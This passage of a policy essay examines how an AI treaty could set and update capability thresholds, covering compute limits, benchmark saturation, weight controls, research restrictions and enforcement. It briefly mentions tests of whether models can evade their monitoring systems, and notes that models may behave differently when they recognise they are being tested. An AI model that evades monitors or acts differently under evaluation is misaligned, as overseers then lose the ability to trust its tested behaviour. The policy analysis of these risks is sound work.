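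Kaplan proposes keeping loss as a measurement and adding a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside each company would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports similar measurements of how much research AI systems perform, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. The research measure would be especially useful to a treaty body because it gives warning that the compute needed for a given capability may soon fall faster.

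Fixed tests become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. The best model scored 43.9 per cent on the general-knowledge test MMLU when researchers published the test in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93 per cent is impossible without cheating. If a treaty had relied on MMLU, its parties would soon have been unable to distinguish a good model from a much better one. This matters less when a treaty targets a fixed danger, because the parties only need to know whether a model has reached a certain level.

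Direct tests of dangerous abilities stay informative for longer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment in which researchers compare how well novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. Developers can state in advance what result would be intolerable. But such trials need many participants and weeks of work, so a government could run them on ten models a year but not on thousands. It would still need a quicker measurement, such as compute or loss, to choose which models to test.

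Each rival must also know that the other has submitted the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. Inspectors would then check that the tested weights match those in use. Scher and Thiergart caution that current chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

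A capability test has two other weaknesses that no equipment can fix. It takes place after training, when the dangerous model already exists, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. A capability-based definition is therefore well suited to deciding who may receive a model's weights, but it comes too late for a treaty meant to prevent the model's creation.

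### Updating clauses and duties that lapse

The parties can give some body the power to change the threshold instead of fixing a schedule, as the European Union's AI Act does. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The exact number matters less because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue against the classification.

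Updating by this route is quick by the standards of legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to a change, and can extend that by another three. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 during that wait, so the Commission would have to allow for the fall when it sets a new figure. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments object.

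The EU could delegate this decision because it already had a Commission, a parliament and a court, which a treaty between the United States and China would lack. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial model. If its members cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can tighten the agreed cuts for everyone without new ratification. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let other states outvote it on AI. If each had a veto instead, either could block an update because the old limit favoured its own companies.

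Rules tend to stay in force after they stop being useful, so a treaty could make its duties lapse unless the parties renew them. It might require secure storage and transfer licences for a particular model for 12 months, then drop these requirements unless the parties found that nobody who was not subject to the controls had an equivalent model. In early 2026, open-weight models matched closed ones after about six to eight months. At that pace, most such duties would end at the first review, which would spare developers pointless paperwork and let inspectors concentrate on newer models.

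The drawback of duties that expire unless renewed is repeated bargaining. Any party that wants a concession on trade or territory can threaten to withhold renewal, and companies cannot plan around a duty that may end in a few months. A dispute unrelated to AI can also end a duty. The New START nuclear treaty had a ten-year term and allowed a single extension of up to five years, so its limits ended in February 2026 regardless of the state of the arsenals.

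Renewal can also become automatic in practice. The main US export control law, passed in 1979, lapsed for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, but presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. The expiry date therefore did not lead to the reconsideration it was meant to produce.

Automatic expiry is dangerous for an obligation that prevents something irreversible. If a ban on publishing weights expired during a dispute and was restored a month later, the parties could not recall the files people had downloaded in the meantime. It would be safer to keep such bans in force by default and require the parties to lift the ban on each model once an equivalent was available. Registration is better suited to automatic expiry, because a government that regrets losing it can ask for the information again.

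### Joining weight duties to limits on chips and training

All of these designs adjust a duty to the falling cost of training, but a treaty could also try to stop rivals from taking advantage of that falling cost. Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes such an agreement. States would forbid training runs above a compute threshold, move every sizeable group of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, and let other states verify their compliance. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

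Barnett applies that term to models that could cause a catastrophe directly, help build another model that could, or do either after modification. He prefers to prevent anyone from training such a model, because containing it afterwards is much harder. Inspectors have to watch large data centres to prevent training, but they would have to watch almost every small cluster in the world to prevent use, since the finished model can run on a few chips. If the model can do AI research, even limited use could produce better methods and make the next dangerous model cheaper to train.

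Deleting a model's weights is not a reliable way to undo its training, because a state cannot prove that it has destroyed every copy. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Barnett adds that even tamper-proof records of the training would not be enough proof, since someone might extract weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outside spy because it controls the building.

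A treaty could still require deletion, because destroying the known copies leaves fewer to steal. But the parties should not relax other duties in return. Barnett recommends at least monitoring what a developer runs after it creates a catastrophically dangerous model, and continuing surveillance in case someone removes the weights. Even that might come too late if someone had taken a copy before the surveillance began.

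### Restricting algorithmic research

The least familiar part of Barnett's agreement is its limit on research. As methods improve, the parties have to lower the training threshold, and eventually people can build dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

If inspectors monitored every cluster of more than 128 H100 chips, a cluster just below that size could still perform about 6×10²³ operations in three months. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would come within that cluster's reach after about 2.9 years if the requirement fell sixfold a year, and after about 7.5 years if limits on research slowed the decline to twofold a year. No treaty has tried such limits, so the twofold rate is an assumption.

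Governments could track the researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett notes that few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a state recruited many of them for a secret programme. This monitoring would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to take part, or if states hid programmes in classified laboratories. It would also become much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves, because interviews with people would reveal little about what those systems were discovering.

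Some advocates of a slowdown would leave research open. Under a proposal called Plan A, as backslashN describes it, states could safely publish algorithmic progress because they would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use it. That works only while dangerous training needs a large cluster, which is why McCandlish's disclosure worried backslashN. Open research also lets outsiders check companies' claims and lets small laboratories take part. But publication cannot be undone, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas states could repair a failure in chip monitoring. If the parties are unsure how long they need the limits to last, they therefore have reason for some caution about publishing the largest efficiency gains.

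### Whether chip limits slow retraining

The US chip rule of November 2026 tests how much longer limits on chips can keep a treaty obligation on model weights useful. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a forecast that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, partly because of export controls, but also because Chinese chips are immature and distillation is being restricted. The best open-weight models were about six to eight months behind in the first half of the year, so the lag would grow by at most about three months.

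That is less than full enforcement should achieve. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year and a rival's own compute grows 2.5-fold, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute takes about nine months to catch up. If chip limits stopped the rival's compute from growing at all, catching up would take 12 months. It would take more than 15 if the rival also lost access to the outputs of stronger models and the compute needed therefore fell only sixfold a year. The forecast is therefore consistent with Chinese developers continuing to add chips, either from domestic factories or by getting round the rules.

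This forecast is weaker evidence than a measured lag, and it combines three causes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of chip limits. A few extra months could be enough for software companies to repair known flaws, but would do little for a treaty meant to keep a capability out of reach for a decade. To achieve that, the parties would have to limit training in every country that had enough chips, including their own.

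### Enforcement, scientific freedom and lost benefits

The most practical objection to such a treaty is that it would be hard to enforce. Smuggled chips leave no records, and states that expect a ban may stockpile hardware beforehand. Some chips are in military data centres that no government wants foreigners to enter. Inspectors can already count chips and install cameras, as Scher and Thiergart point out, but only where a state lets them in. Most of the less intrusive methods still need years of development. If two rivals could not trust any monitoring device, they might have to switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which would also end the harmless uses of AI.

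Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep mistrust. The comparison supports the idea that rivals can agree to inspections when they are frightened enough. It is weaker on detection, because a rack of computers is easier to hide than a missile, and a copied file is easier still. Barnett also accepts that deterring violations might, in extreme cases, require military force. Such a threat could itself start a war if the evidence of cheating were ambiguous.

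Limits on research could also hold back useful science, because the methods that make dangerous models cheaper also make medical and scientific models cheaper and let universities do work that only large companies can otherwise afford. A researcher often cannot predict which use will matter more. If officials can forbid a line of enquiry or question scientists about unpublished ideas, people may avoid legitimate work that looks similar to what is forbidden. Barnett would target the limits narrowly at general AI capabilities but does not define their exact scope, on which much of the harm to science would depend. The limits might also be partly unlawful in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

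Barnett's agreement would preserve the benefits of existing models, but it would delay any cures or inventions that required better ones, possibly for years. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely.

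Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would first pause AI research, to gain time and show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. Domestic rules, guarded weights and chip limits might give a leading country the year or two that a shorter effort would need, but if the work takes a decade, they would stop being effective long before it was finished, and only an agreement that covers training in both countries could provide enough time.
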